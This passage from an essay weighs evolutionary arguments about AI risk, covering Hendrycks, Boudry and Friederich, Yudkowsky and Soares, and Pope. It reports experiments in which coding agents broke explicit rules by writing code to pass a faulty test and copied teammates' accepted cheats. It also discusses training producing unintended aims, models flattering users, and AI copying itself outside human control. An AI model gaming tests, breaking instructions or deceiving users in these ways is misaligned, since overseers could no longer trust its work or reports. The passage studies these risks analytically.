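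Boudry and Friederich also suggest that natural selection becomes less important as intelligence spreads. People already control the breeding of farm animals, and a superintelligent AI would probably design its own successors instead of leaving them to blind competition. This weakens Hendrycks's argument but doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because such an AI could design successors to suit itself rather than people.

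### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Recent experiments offer a way to check how far groups of AI agents already behave like an evolving population. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade agents to write code designed to get past the faulty test, and in the first experiment only 7% of agents working alone wrote such code.

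Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of submitted code. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12% after three rounds.

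The experiments clearly meet Lewontin's condition of variation, since some agents cheated and others didn't. They also show a difference in success, because agents copied cheats labelled as accepted far more often than the same cheats labelled as rejected or left unlabelled. Even in the networks, where no code carried a label, agents could see that honest solutions had failed the test.

Inheritance is much weaker. The models' weights never changed, so what an agent picked up from its teammates lasted only while it had the relevant text to read. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier been shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the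 networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In terms of the Price equation, moving to a new problem cancelled the gain from copying.

The cheating therefore spread more like a habit than like a gene. Hendrycks counts imitation as inheritance, so by his definition the networks briefly contained a small evolving population. But nothing accumulated over many generations, and cheating did not make any agent better at surviving or gaining power. People had also set up the faulty test that rewarded cheating, so Boudry and Friederich could describe the experiments as domestication by a careless breeder.

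The experiments show that penalties can fail when rejected work stays where others can copy it. This could not happen in the worked example, in which a withdrawn agent left no successors. When an AI reviewer read the code in Vaid's teams, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway, because they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass.

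Inheritance would become stronger if companies trained new models on work that agent teams produced and automated checks accepted. A cheat could then pass into the next model's weights, and deleting a shared record would not remove it. Vaid mentions systems in which accepted work shapes later agents, but the experiments did not test training.

### Human evolution as an analogy for training

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection in effect trained human ancestors on one measure, how many copies of their genes survived, but did not produce people who care about that measure. People like sweet food because sugar once reliably supplied energy, but they now make sweeteners with no calories. They also like sex, but they invented contraception so that they could have it without conceiving.

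Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers so that its outputs score better. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different aims could produce that behaviour. The differences between these aims would matter only when the AI had new options, as people did once they understood chemistry. An AI trained to please its users might want something that merely coincided with pleasing them during training, and might find a way to get it without involving users.

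Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks such comparisons prove very little. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises a related analogy. Human abilities grew enormously in a short stretch of evolutionary time, so some people expect an AI's abilities to leap ahead of its training in the same way. Pope answers that the human leap had a cause specific to evolution. Animals learn over billions of steps during their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, and only slight genetic changes reach the next generation. When people became able to pass on what they had learned, their knowledge could accumulate. Gradient descent keeps what a network has learned from one step to the next, so there is no similar loss to eliminate.

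Pope may exaggerate how much earlier animals lost of what they learned, since many species learn from their parents. But the explanation is a good reason not to predict a sudden leap in AI abilities from human history alone. Pope also objects more generally to drawing inferences about machine learning from biological evolution, comparing them to conclusions about "cheesy humor from actual dairy products". The two processes have different causes, though people call both optimisation.

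Pope gives the example of a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. When its cars explode, he argues, nobody should conclude anything about other companies' cars. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if major companies did this and came to dominate the market, it would show that a process can be very successful and still make terrible mistakes.

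Both points seem right, and they limit what the analogy can show. Human evolution proves that selecting for one result can produce minds that want another, but it doesn't show how often this happens when engineers do the selecting. Natural selection could change only genes, which built brains that then learned their preferences from experience, while gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Unlike evolution, engineers can also notice an unwanted behaviour and train against it. But they still see mainly outputs, and a network could learn to produce the right ones for the wrong reasons.

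The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of analogy. Someone thinking of contraception will expect training to produce unintended aims, while someone thinking of sheepdogs will expect it to produce roughly what the developers wanted. Experiments on whether alignment training generalises are better evidence than either analogy because they test AI training itself.

### Biologists' questions and engineers' questions

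Evolutionary arguments require at least two kinds of expertise, and an expert in one field may have no training in the other.

| Claim | Who is best placed to judge it |
|---|---|
| Variation, inheritance and differential success are enough for natural selection | Evolutionary biologists |
| Blind selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and breeding often doesn't | Evolutionary biologists |
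| Harmful traits can pass from one AI model to the next | Computer scientists |
| Developers can detect harmful traits before they release a model | Computer scientists |
| Customers and regulators will penalise those traits enough | Economists, political scientists |
| AI systems can copy themselves and keep changing outside human control | Computer security specialists, with biologists' help |
| Human evolution resembles AI training closely enough to predict its results | Biologists and computer scientists together |

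A biologist can explain why resistant bacteria survive antibiotics, but that knowledge doesn't show whether an AI model has a trait that inspectors will miss. A machine learning engineer can look for that trait, but may assume too quickly that because animals want to survive, a more intelligent system will too.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accuses many AI experts of being naive about biology and psychology. Animals have lasting drives because genes that produced those drives left more copies. Boudry argues that a language model gains nothing from a deceptive answer, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is a useful caution about the word "goal", but the claim about spread is too strong. If users prefer a model because it flatters them, the company may well train the next one in the same way. Boudry also writes that AI systems sit idle until somebody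 asks them for something. That is a claim about software, and it has little bearing on an agent that has already received a task and will work on it for hours.

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues also appeal to expertise. They call it alarming that a top AI safety expert, Hendrycks, and a team including a leading evolutionary theorist have a converging "intuition" that governments should act immediately. The agreement is not independent, because they cite Hendrycks's paper to support one of their arguments. Still, two evolutionary biologists examined his reasoning and found it sound where it concerned their subject, which gives it some support. Their expertise adds much less support to the claim that dangerous AI evolution is close, which depends mainly on what present systems can do.

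Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose replacing such judgements with measurements, which regulators would use to assess whether an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Biologists would have to help decide what counts as inheritance, and engineers would have to measure it in working systems. Vaid's comparison of 39% with 32%, for agents that received only a predecessor's notes, is a small example of such a measurement.
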